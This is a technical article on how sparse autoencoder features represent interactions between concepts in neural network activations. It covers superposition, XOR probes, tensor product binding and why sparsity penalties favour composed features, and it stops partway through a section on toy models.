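# How Sparse Dictionary Features Represent Interactions Between Concepts, and Whether Ablating Them Removes Behaviour

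## How a sparse dictionary describes a network's activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, called an activation, which is a vector x with n entries whose values depend on the input. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it has one activation for every layer and token position. Much interpretability research tries to work out which properties of the input an activation represents, and which of those properties affect the output.

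Individual neurons are poor units for describing activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To avoid this mixing, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. A concept is a property of the world, such as being blue or being written in Korean. Researchers hope that features and concepts match one to one, but they often do not.

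### Concepts as directions

Most language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through a shared vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this stream as the sum of a token's embedding (its initial vector) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, then adds its output back to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may point anywhere in the space.

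The working assumption is that each concept has a direction and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present:

x = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of concept i and sᵢ is how strongly the concept is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite the arithmetic of word vectors as evidence for this linear form, since "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They also point out that only the step from the strengths sᵢ to the activation has to be linear. Working out from raw text or pixels that something is blue may take a very nonlinear computation.

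A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has use for far more concepts than that. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with n. The toy-model researchers trained a tiny network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so measuring one concept along its direction also picks up about 31% of the strength of any neighbour that is present, an effect called interference.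 *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which returns to the same toy model, notes that directions have to overlap once the represented concepts outnumber the dimensions.

Superposition works because few concepts are present at once. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a trade-off between how many concepts a group of neurons can represent and how freely those concepts can combine. A group of m on-off neurons can represent m concepts that combine freely, or a number of items exponential in m if the items never combine. Networks seem to fall in between, with many concepts that can combine only to a limited extent, which suggests that problems would arise when concepts combine.

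### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the superposition. Up to small differences of notation, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

z = S(ReLU(Ex + b))

x̂ = Dz + b′

The encoder matrix E has one row for each of the m features, with m usually much larger than n. Multiplying a row by x measures how well the activation matches that feature, and the bias b shifts the result. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. S is any further step that limits the number of active features; in the simplest SAEs it does nothing. The result z lists the activation strengths of all the features, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength zᵢ by that feature's decoder direction dᵢ, a column of D, and adds the results to a constant vector b′.

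Training adjusts E, D and the biases to minimise a loss averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for sparsity. L0 is the number of active features, which is what people usually mean by sparsity. TopK drops the L1 penalty and limits L0 directly by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats two later designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, as the state of the art. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU zeroes any strength below a threshold. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 version on a layer of 512 neurons, training dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion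 activations.

The reconstruction is never perfect. The reconstruction error e = x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce, so the exact statement is

x = b′ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e

Someone who reads only the features does not see e, but the later layers of the network still receive it.

Theory gives a reason to expect the method to work. In *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) assume that activations are sparse sums of unit-length concept directions, and that no two directions overlap by more than a small amount ε. Under these assumptions, a large enough dictionary built from the concept directions themselves has a squared error of order ε². This shows that a good dictionary exists, but not that training will find it.

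The loss does not depend on what the network does with x afterwards. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a feature's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check. But Apollo Research concluded in its post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* that features that account well for the activations need not be the ones the model's own computations use. A transcoder partly addresses this concern. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it is trained to predict the network's activation at the next layer, so it has to model a step of computation.

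### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations or features. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, or to some neutral reference value, while the network runs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) ablates a feature by replacing x with x − zᵢdᵢ and then running the remaining layers, which leaves the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation to strengthen or weaken a concept.

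A direction that identifies a concept well in a network's activations can work poorly for changing the network's output. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested this in three models that take both images and text. They removed the component of each activation along one colour's direction and added the same amount along another's. After one such swap, a model described a photograph of a red rose as blue. With directions obtained by averaging the activations for each colour, the swap succeeded in 84.7% to 95.7% of attempts, depending on the model. With directions taken from probes, it succeeded in 3.7% of attempts in two of the models and 61.1% in the third. The probe directions presumably reflected a difference between the colours in the training images that the models made little use of.

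### What counts as an interaction

Take two concepts that are each either present or absent, and write a = 1 or 0 for one and b = 1 or 0 for the other. Let y be anything that might depend on them, such as the network's confidence in an answer. There are four cases, and four coefficients describe them exactly:

y = c + αa + βb + γab

| a | b | y | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | c | 0 | 0 |
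| 1 | 0 | c + α | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | c + β | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | c + α + β + γ | 1 | 0 |

The coefficient γ is the interaction. Writing y₁₀ for the value of y when a is present and b absent, and so on, the table gives

γ = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

Adding the concept a changes y by α when b is absent and by α + γ when b is present. If γ = 0, these two changes are equal, and adding both concepts changes y by α + β, the sum of their separate effects. AND, which is 1 only when both concepts are present, has α = β = 0 and γ = 1. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one is present, has α = β = 1 and γ = −2.

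AND and XOR both involve an interaction between a and b, but AND is easier for a later computation to produce. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a weighted sum followed by a threshold can compute AND, because a + b exceeds 1.5 only when both are 1. No choice of weights and threshold can compute XOR. The sum would have to exceed the threshold when only a is 1 and when only b is 1, but not when both are 0. Any weights that meet these conditions also put the sum above the threshold when both are 1, where XOR should be 0.

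The scale of y affects the size of γ and can determine whether it is zero. Suppose each of two concepts doubles the probability of a word, from 0.1 to 0.2, and both together raise it to 0.4. Then γ is 0.1 if y is the probability, but zero if y is its logarithm. So a claim that two features interact needs to include what was measured, such as probability or log probability.

The same formula applies when y is a vector. The SAE's decoder has γ = 0 because it contains no product zᵢzⱼ, so two features active at given strengths contribute the sum of what each contributes alone. But the encoder is nonlinear, so two concepts can interact in their effect on a single feature's strength. One feature might be active only when both concepts are present, and another only when the first is present without the second. If each has strength 1 when active, the first has γ = 1 and the second has γ = −1. Any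 interaction in an SAE's reconstruction must come from non-additive feature strengths like these.

### Co-occurrence, activations and behaviour

People use the word "interaction" for at least three different facts, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

Co-occurrence is a property of the data. Suppose half of the objects in a collection are blue and half are square. If colour and shape were unrelated, a quarter of the objects would be blue squares. If 45% are blue squares, the two properties co-occur more often than chance predicts, but we can't infer from this how a network represents a blue square.

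A layer's activation for a blue square is non-additive if it contains something beyond what blue and square each contribute, so that γ, now a vector, is not zero. This can happen even if colour and shape are statistically unrelated. Koromilas and colleagues illustrate non-additivity with the word "Starbucks". The sum of a "star" direction and a "coffee" direction is the same whether a text mentions a star and coffee separately or mentions the company. If the network represents the company separately, the sum does not include that representation.

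Behaviour can depend on a combination of concepts even when the activation is a plain sum of them, because later layers can combine them. For example, a model asked whether a picture shows a blue square should say yes only when both concepts are present (a logical AND), and the later layers can compute this from the sum. Ma and colleagues define interaction in terms of behaviour, with a and b recording whether each of two features is kept or ablated and y measuring the model's behaviour. They prove that the features' individual effects fully account for y if the rest of the computation is affine (a linear map plus a constant) over the activations tested. The remaining layers of a real network generally are not affine, so a linear decoder does not guarantee that its features' effects on behaviour will add.

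### Four coloured shapes

A small example from the Apollo Research post shows the difference between these. Olah discusses a similar one borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. A network represents four objects, each either blue or red and either a square or a circle, and later layers use colour and shape separately. Each colour and each shape has its own vector, and the four vectors are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other). Each activation is the sum of one colour vector and one shape vector.

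| Object | Activation | Coordinates (blue, red, square, circle) |
|---|---|---|
| blue square | u_blue + v_square | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| blue circle | u_blue + v_circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| red square | u_red + v_square | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| red circle | u_red + v_circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

If a stands for blue and b for square, the interaction is the activation for the blue square, minus those for the blue circle and the red square, plus that for the red circle. The coordinates cancel to zero, so the activations are additive. A probe can still pick out the blue square by adding the blue and square coordinates and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5, so a successful probe for a combination doesn't show that the activation holds anything beyond the two parts. A linear probe for "blue square or red circle" would fail here, because that condition is the negation of XOR. Olah observes that such a probe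 can succeed on a code with one neuron per colour-and-shape pair, and that a probe for "red" would also succeed on that code even though none of its neurons stands for red.

Two different dictionaries of four features reproduce these activations exactly. One has a feature for each colour and each shape, so two features are active for every object. The other has a feature for each object. Its blue-square feature, for example, can have encoder row u_blue + v_square, bias −1 and decoder direction u_blue + v_square, which gives an activation of 1 for the blue square and 0 for the other three objects. Because only one feature is active at a time in this second dictionary, a sparsity penalty tends to favour it, even though the later layers use colour and shape separately.

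Real activations only partly resemble the example. Savietto and colleagues found that their directions for 36 colour-and-shape pairs separated cleanly by colour and by shape in all three models. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested a wider range of image models and concepts. A sum of one vector per concept explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variance in the part of the activation that carried the concepts, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions belonging to different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, so they were nearly perpendicular. If concepts combined purely by addition, much less variance would be left unexplained, though some of the unexplained variance may be unrelated to interactions.

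For a dictionary trained on a real network, it is uncertain whether the combination of two concepts that occur together ends up in its own feature, spread over several features, or in the reconstruction error. It is also uncertain whether ablating the features assigned to a concept removes the behaviour that relied on it, and what else changes as a result. In the example, the effect of ablation depends on how the combination is represented. Ablating a "blue" feature removes the blue from both blue objects, while ablating a "blue square" feature leaves the blue circle unchanged.

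## What a network's activations contain when two concepts occur together

Whether a dictionary needs a feature specifically for "blue square" depends partly on whether the network's activations contain anything specific to blue squares. Researchers can investigate this before training a dictionary, usually by training a probe for the combination. What a successful probe shows depends on the combination.

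### Why AND comes free and XOR does not

Suppose that concept a adds a vector u to the activation, concept b adds a vector v, and nothing else varies. If m is the activation with neither concept, the four possible activations are m, m + u, m + v and m + u + v. These points form a parallelogram unless u and v lie along the same line. A linear probe with a threshold draws a straight boundary, which can separate any one corner of a parallelogram from the other three. The probe can therefore detect "a and b" without the network adding anything specific to the combination, as with the blue square in the earlier example. It can also detect "a or b" by separating the opposite corner. The margin is narrower for these combinations than for a single concept. If u and v are perpendicular and of length one, the best boundary for a alone lies 0.5 from the nearest corners, while the best boundary for "a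 and b" lies about 0.35 from them.

A threshold on a weighted sum of a and b cannot compute XOR, because it would have to separate two opposite corners of the input square from the other two.

If the activation is m with neither concept, m + u with only a, and m + v with only b, then it can be written as m + u + v + γ with both. When γ has a component outside the plane of u and v, these four points form a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate any subset of them from the rest. A linear probe can then read every Boolean function of a and b, including XOR, which it can't read when γ is zero. A perfect XOR probe is therefore evidence that γ is not zero, whereas a perfect AND probe is not, because AND is readable even without γ. But a perfect XOR probe is little evidence of how large γ is. The probe can put a large weight on γ's direction, so a very small γ is enough if the noise in that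 direction is smaller still.

This assumes that each concept is either on or off. If two concepts' strengths are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and "present" means above 0.5, the cases with both present fill a square in one corner of a larger square. No straight line separates that small square from the rest, so a linear readout would need more than the two strengths to compute even AND.

### XOR probes in LLaMA-2-13B

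In January 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks ran experiments to show that a language model would not represent XORs it had no use for, but the results indicated that it did. Marks took 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated versions, and put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text had three on-off properties: whether it started with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%. The probes took as input the layer-14 activation at the final full stop, a vector of 5,120 numbers.

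A probe that detects only whether at least one of "Alice" and "not" is present gets three of the four cases of "Alice XOR not" right, so the baseline for an XOR probe is 75%. In every case Marks tried, some linear probe classified the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly. Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the statements without negation, so that a linear probe could no longer detect "not". Probes could still detect "Alice XOR not" and "not XOR true". In another variation, each text ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and probes could also detect the XOR of those two choices, although it has no obvious use.

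The test was imperfect because a statement could be in the training set while its negation was in the test set. Another researcher also had less success in a preliminary attempt to reproduce the result with a different model and product reviews. Probes for the separate properties were over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, no better than the baseline.

Marks also found it puzzling that probes often work on kinds of text they were not trained on. Suppose a probe for a is trained only on examples without b. On those examples, a and "a XOR b" are the same, so the probe should rely on both directions. On examples with b, they are opposites, so if the two directions were equally strong, their contributions would cancel and the probe would be right half the time. In Marks's data, a probe for truth trained on "Alice" statements still worked well on "Bob" statements, though transfer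 from plain to negated statements was worse.

A small γ would account for both findings. Let d be the change that a makes to the activation, averaged over the cases with and without b. Then a adds d − γ/2 when b is absent and d + γ/2 when b is present. If γ is perpendicular to d, the inner product of these two changes is

|d|² − |γ|²/4

which falls to zero when γ is twice as long as d. That is the equal-strength case in Marks's argument. If γ is only half as long as d, the two changes have a cosine of 0.88, and a probe trained without b should transfer well. With a and b equally strong and perpendicular, and the four cases equally common, a γ of that length would account for just 3% of the variance, and XOR would still be perfectly readable if there were little noise in its direction. Marks's plots fit this picture. The property "not" lay along the direction of greatest variation in the data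 and "Alice" along the third greatest, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

### Where the extra direction could come from

The model may compute the XOR because it is useful. This is plausible for combinations with "not", since negation reverses the truth of a statement, but much less plausible for "true" and "banana". Alternatively, early layers may compute many combinations in advance because the information available at that stage doesn't determine which ones later layers will need.

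A third explanation is interference, in which the network's representation of a changes slightly when b is present, even though the network never computes the XOR itself. Attention heads, which copy information between tokens, could cause this. Each head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so a head that copies both a and b will copy less of a when b is present. Neurons that respond to both concepts could have a similar effect by saturating.

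Marks also tested whether many layers of arbitrary nonlinear computation would be enough to make an XOR readable. As a control, he used a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with the entries of each weight matrix shuffled along its last dimension, which destroys what the model learned but keeps many of the statistics of its weights. "Alice" and "not" were still readable, but the probe for their XOR did no better than 75%. So the XOR in the real model seems to depend on something the model learned.

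A toy model complicates this conclusion. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 100 on-off inputs, of which three were on at a time. A linear readout had to report the AND of every pair of inputs. There are 4,950 pairs, so the layer could not give each its own neuron. Instead, each neuron gave every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible pattern, and every neuron contributed to every output. For any two inputs a and b, this produces four types of neuron. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are:

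| a | b | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| γ | | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

A neuron with weights 0.1 and −0.25 responds to a only when b is absent, so its γ is not zero. Adding the outputs of the first and last neuron types, subtracting those of the middle two, and multiplying the result by 4 gives AND exactly. Other weighted sums can give any other Boolean function of a and b, including XOR. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons.

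Newgas also offers an answer to the puzzle about probes. With these numbers, reading a single input requires weights of at most 4, while reading the XOR requires weights of up to about 13. Ordinary training penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either direction tends to use the single-input direction.

The toy model was trained to compute combinations, but a similar pattern appeared when only the readout was trained, on top of a random, frozen first layer. Random nonlinear layers can therefore make combinations readable, at least with clean, sparse inputs and plenty of neurons. In a separate simulation, a reader of Marks's results passed random on-off inputs through ten random ReLU layers and could read XORs only if each input was duplicated many times. Marks's shuffled model may have failed because its fourteen shuffled layers added enough noise to hide a weak interaction. If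 so, the control rules out less than it seems to.

The three explanations lead to different predictions. If the model computed an interaction for a purpose, removing it from the activations should hurt performance. If the interaction is only interference, removing it should do little harm. Similar interactions should then also appear in networks that had no use for the combination in training, and they should grow stronger as a network packs in more concepts. If the model computes combinations in advance, they should be common in early layers and fade in later ones, and they should be rarer in models trained under pressure to be compact.

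In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the removal test to a task that depends on combinations of concepts. Each prompt gives the dates of a conference, such as January 13 to March 13, and asks when an equally long period starting on May 13 ends. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on all 1,728 choices of the three months and split each final-token activation exactly into an overall average, a part for each month alone, a part for each pair of months, and a part for all three together. The pair parts extend γ from on-off concepts to variables with twelve values.

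All three pair parts were clearly organised by the difference between their two months. Subtracting the part for the first and second months, whose difference the model needs for the answer, sharply reduced accuracy when done around layers 15 to 17. Subtracting either of the other two barely changed it. From about layer 18, the model depended instead on the three-way part, which by then was organised by the correct answer. Results on control prompts suggested that the structure in the pair parts can arise simply because two months occur together in a prompt.

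So the same activation can contain interactions that the model uses and others that it does not, and one explanation need not cover them all. The unused ones could be interference or combinations computed in advance, which this experiment doesn't distinguish. A combination that seems useless in one task might matter in another.

### Binding a word to its position

Some interactions are unavoidable because an activation has to record which concepts belong together. Adding one vector for each of "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" gives the same total for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle. Tensor product representations solve this problem by binding each filler, such as a word, to a role, such as "subject". They multiply every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector to get a grid of numbers, written f ⊗ r, and then add the grids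 for all the pairs.

In a small example that leaves out the verb, "chef" is the filler (1, 2), "actor" is the filler (3, 1), subject is the role (1, 0), and object is the role (1, 1).

| Sentence | Sum of the two word vectors | Sum of the bound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The chef sees the actor | (4, 3) | rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) |
| The actor sees the chef | (4, 3) | rows (4, 1) and (3, 2) |

The plain sums are identical, but the grids differ. Taking the inner product of each row with (1, −1) recovers the subject, because this vector has inner product 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The first grid gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for "chef". The second gives 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, so the result is (3, 1), the vector for "actor". An unbinding vector like this exists for each role whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

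Whether this code contains an interaction depends on what counts as a concept. If each concept is a word in a particular role, such as "chef as subject" or "actor as object", the concepts' vectors add and there is no interaction. If the word and its role are separate variables, the effect of changing "chef" to "actor" depends on the role, and the interaction term γ is the difference between the two words' vectors bound to the difference between the two roles' vectors.

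*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tested whether real activations have this form. Zhang and McCoy trained an encoder to predict a frozen network's activations from a list of filler-role pairs, using learned vectors for the fillers and roles followed by a linear map. When they replaced the true activations with the predictions in small recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-token sequences, the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. They also tested sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For these sentences, the predictions explained over 90% of the variance in three sentence-embedding models, but only a little over 60% in three large language models.

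An SAE was derived from the fitted encoder without training, with one feature for each of the 159 filler-role pairs. The encoder row for "chef as subject" undoes the linear map, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with the vector for "chef". All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single row of weights. The table compares this SAE with an ordinary trained TopK SAE. R² is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs, and quality is the probability that a concept's feature is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it.

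| Model | TopK R² | TopK quality | Derived R² | Derived quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 72.5% | 0.93 | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 92.6% | 0.97 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 | 80.8% | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 94.1% | 0.99 | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98 | 94.0% | 0.98 | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 97.9% | 0.98 | 99.9% |

The comparison of quality favours the derived SAE because it starts from the right list of concepts, whereas the TopK SAE has to find them. SAEs that Zhang and McCoy trained with labels for the concepts also scored at least 97%. High scores on sentences this uniform don't establish that the networks bind by multiplication, since a list of unrelated vectors, one per pair, could reconstruct the same activations. But the encoder also worked for filler-role pairs left out of its training, which supports binding because it could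 predict those pairs only by reusing what it had learned about each filler and each role.

If activations do have this structure, an ordinary dictionary represents only part of it. "Chef as subject" and "chef as object" become separate features, and the dictionary doesn't represent the fact that they share a filler, "chef". Dictionaries with multiplicative terms can represent this kind of link.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

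The account so far gives each concept a single direction, but some concepts seem to need a plane or a larger space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a multi-dimensional representation is more than a bundle of simpler ones. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, p and q, that meet either of two conditions:

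- p and q are statistically independent, so that P(p, q) = P(p)P(q).
- The distribution is a mixture of two parts that do not overlap, and in one of them q is always zero.

A representation is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in this way. A location is reducible because latitude and longitude can be roughly independent. A dog's breed is reducible if each breed has its own direction, since a dog of one breed has no component along the other breeds' directions.

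The days of the week, equally spaced around a circle, are irreducible. Knowing one coordinate of a point on the circle narrows the other to at most two values, so the coordinates are far from independent. A straight line passes through at most two of the seven points, so no choice of axes puts one coordinate at zero for most of the days. Real data never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility with two indices: the smallest mutual information between the two groups of coordinates under any rotation, and the largest share of points that fall close to zero along some direction.

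"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for irreducible representations, which are multi-dimensional and can't be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. It grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions and examined what each group reconstructed on its own. In GPT-2, three groups arranged days, months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility out of 1,000 groups. The paper also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

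To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the weekday problems, so having the circles doesn't mean that a model can calculate with them.

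Arithmetic on a circle involves interactions. If the starting day is at angle θ and the duration is a turn of φ, the answer has the coordinate

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

which contains products of a coordinate of the day and a coordinate of the duration. Any activation that places the answer on such a circle is therefore non-additive in the day and the duration.

It is unclear how common irreducible representations are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed them. Their definition is purely statistical, so meeting it does not by itself show that a model treats the representation as one unit.

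### How large the interaction is

The size of γ varies with the layer, the task and the choice of concepts. Some of the best evidence that γ can be small comes from recent coding models. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's internal state for a programming task is roughly a sum of separate parts for the function to compute, the programming language and the strategy (iteration or recursion). If it is, the edit to the internal state that turns "sum the digits" into "multiply the digits" should be the same in every programming language.

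The researchers estimated such edits from other languages, applied them to the model's stored state, and blocked further access to the task description. An edit succeeded if the resulting program passed six unit tests. In three transformer-based models (two versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-27B) and one recurrent model, edits from other languages generally recovered most of the effect of edits estimated in the same language. Separate edits for function and language also combined well, even when the prompt specified neither. Adding the strategy as a third edit was substantially harder. The conditions were favourable because the researchers chose models and tasks for which the stored state was enough to write the program, and the prompts shared their exact wording. A program can also pass its tests despite a moderate γ, as long as γ doesn't push the model towards a different program.

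γ can be small in the activations and large in the output. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from several Markov chains, where the next token depends jointly on the current token and on which chain is running. They prove that two further transformer blocks can approximate the best prediction from an activation that is the sum of one vector for the chain and one for the current token. Their trained models learned approximately such a sum in some layers.

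Additivity is a worse approximation in other cases, possibly including the image models of the previous section. On the months task, the model uses the interaction between concepts to produce its answer. At layer 15, for one set of prompts, Arora and colleagues measured an average length of 2.3 to 5.9 for the pair interaction that the model uses, depending on how far apart the two months are. The two pair interactions that it does not use had average lengths of 0.9 to 3.2 (leaving out cases where both months are the same). Until about layer 17, keeping only the overall average and the useful pair interaction at the final token left the model's performance about the same. In later layers, keeping only the average and the three-way interaction made the model more accurate than the unmodified version.

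For unrelated concepts, the interaction term γ is probably small compared with their separate effects, but it can contain most of the information needed for a task that combines them. Because an SAE's loss doesn't measure how the network uses the activation, a dictionary can omit a small interaction with almost no increase in loss, even if the model's answer depends on it.

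## Why sparsity favours one feature per combination

A dictionary can learn a "blue square" feature even if the network adds nothing special when blue and square occur together, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two.

### The cost of describing a blue square

In the example of the four coloured shapes, the colour and shape vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Comparing L1 penalties only makes sense if all decoder directions have the same length. Otherwise an SAE could halve its penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction, without changing the reconstruction. Training often prevents this by keeping decoder directions at length one.

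A dictionary of colours and shapes then describes the blue square with two features, each of strength 1. A dictionary of objects describes it with one feature in the direction (u_blue + v_square)/√2, which has strength √2 because the activation has length √2.

| Dictionary | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per colour and per shape | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| One feature per object | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

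Multiplying the row and bias of the earlier blue-square encoder by √2 gives this strength on the blue square and still gives zero on the other three objects. Both dictionaries have the same size and no reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, and the same dictionary has the lower loss for every positive λ.

The same holds for larger combinations. Strengths are never negative and directions have length one, so by the triangle inequality the strengths must add up to at least the length of the reconstruction. A single feature that points in the same direction as the activation reaches this minimum. If k perpendicular concepts occur together, each with strength 1, the strengths add up to k with separate features but only √k with one composed feature. For ten concepts, the totals are 10 and about 3.2.

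The main obstacle to composed features is their number. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate features or 100 composed ones, and adding ten sizes raises those totals to 30 or 1,000. A dictionary of limited size can't have a feature for every combination, so it has to represent at least some activations with separate features.

Composed features can also have a higher L0 than separate ones when several concepts from each group are present at once. In the comments on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the Apollo researchers gave the example of two groups of nine concepts, with three from each group present at a time. Eighteen separate features give an L0 of 6. If each of the 81 possible pairs has a feature that is active whenever both its concepts are present, L0 is 9, so a well-tuned SAE should learn the separate features. This holds for SAEs that limit L0, but an L1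 penalty favours the pair features. Nine pair features of strength √2/3 reconstruct the activation exactly with a total L1 of about 4.2, compared with 6 for the six separate features. The choice of sparsity measure can therefore determine which dictionary is favoured, regardless of what the network does.

### Common pairs and rare concepts

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, made an early version of this argument and also warned that composed features can crowd out rare concepts. Suppose a network represents three concepts, the first two common and the third rare, and an SAE has room for three features. The SAE could learn one feature per concept. It could instead learn one for the first concept alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together, leaving the third concept in the reconstruction error.

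The second option needs a slightly more complicated encoder. The feature for the first concept alone must have a negative weight on the second, so that it is inactive when both are present. This option lowers the sparsity penalty by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ, whenever the first two concepts occur together. Each time the third concept occurs, the squared error rises by 1, but the penalty falls by λ because the SAE doesn't represent that concept. With λ = 0.1, the second option gives a lower total loss if the first two concepts occur together more than about 15 times as often as the third occurs. Frequencies in language vary by far more than that. A wider dictionary has room for the third concept, but if the first two occur in varying proportions, the SAE may use the extra features for different mixtures of them instead.

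Till thought this explained some of the features that Bricken and colleagues had found, such as one for "the" in mathematical prose and another for "the" in physics writing. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that the network itself might represent such fine distinctions. On Till's account, the network could represent the word and the subject area separately, and the SAE would still learn the combinations because they are common.

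Till proposed a loss term that penalises decoder directions that are close to each other, since the features for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics share a component. A reader tried this on a one-layer language model with a dictionary of 8,192 features. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with L0 at about 17 or 18 in both cases. So decoder directions can be spread further apart with little loss in reconstruction quality, but this doesn't establish that the new directions are closer to the ones the network uses.

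### Toy models with known concepts

In a toy model, the researcher chooses the concepts and can check whether the SAE recovers them. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used two groups of two concepts in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. A small network had to represent all four concepts in two dimensions. It stored each group's two concepts as opposite directions, with one group on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. The researchers then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations.

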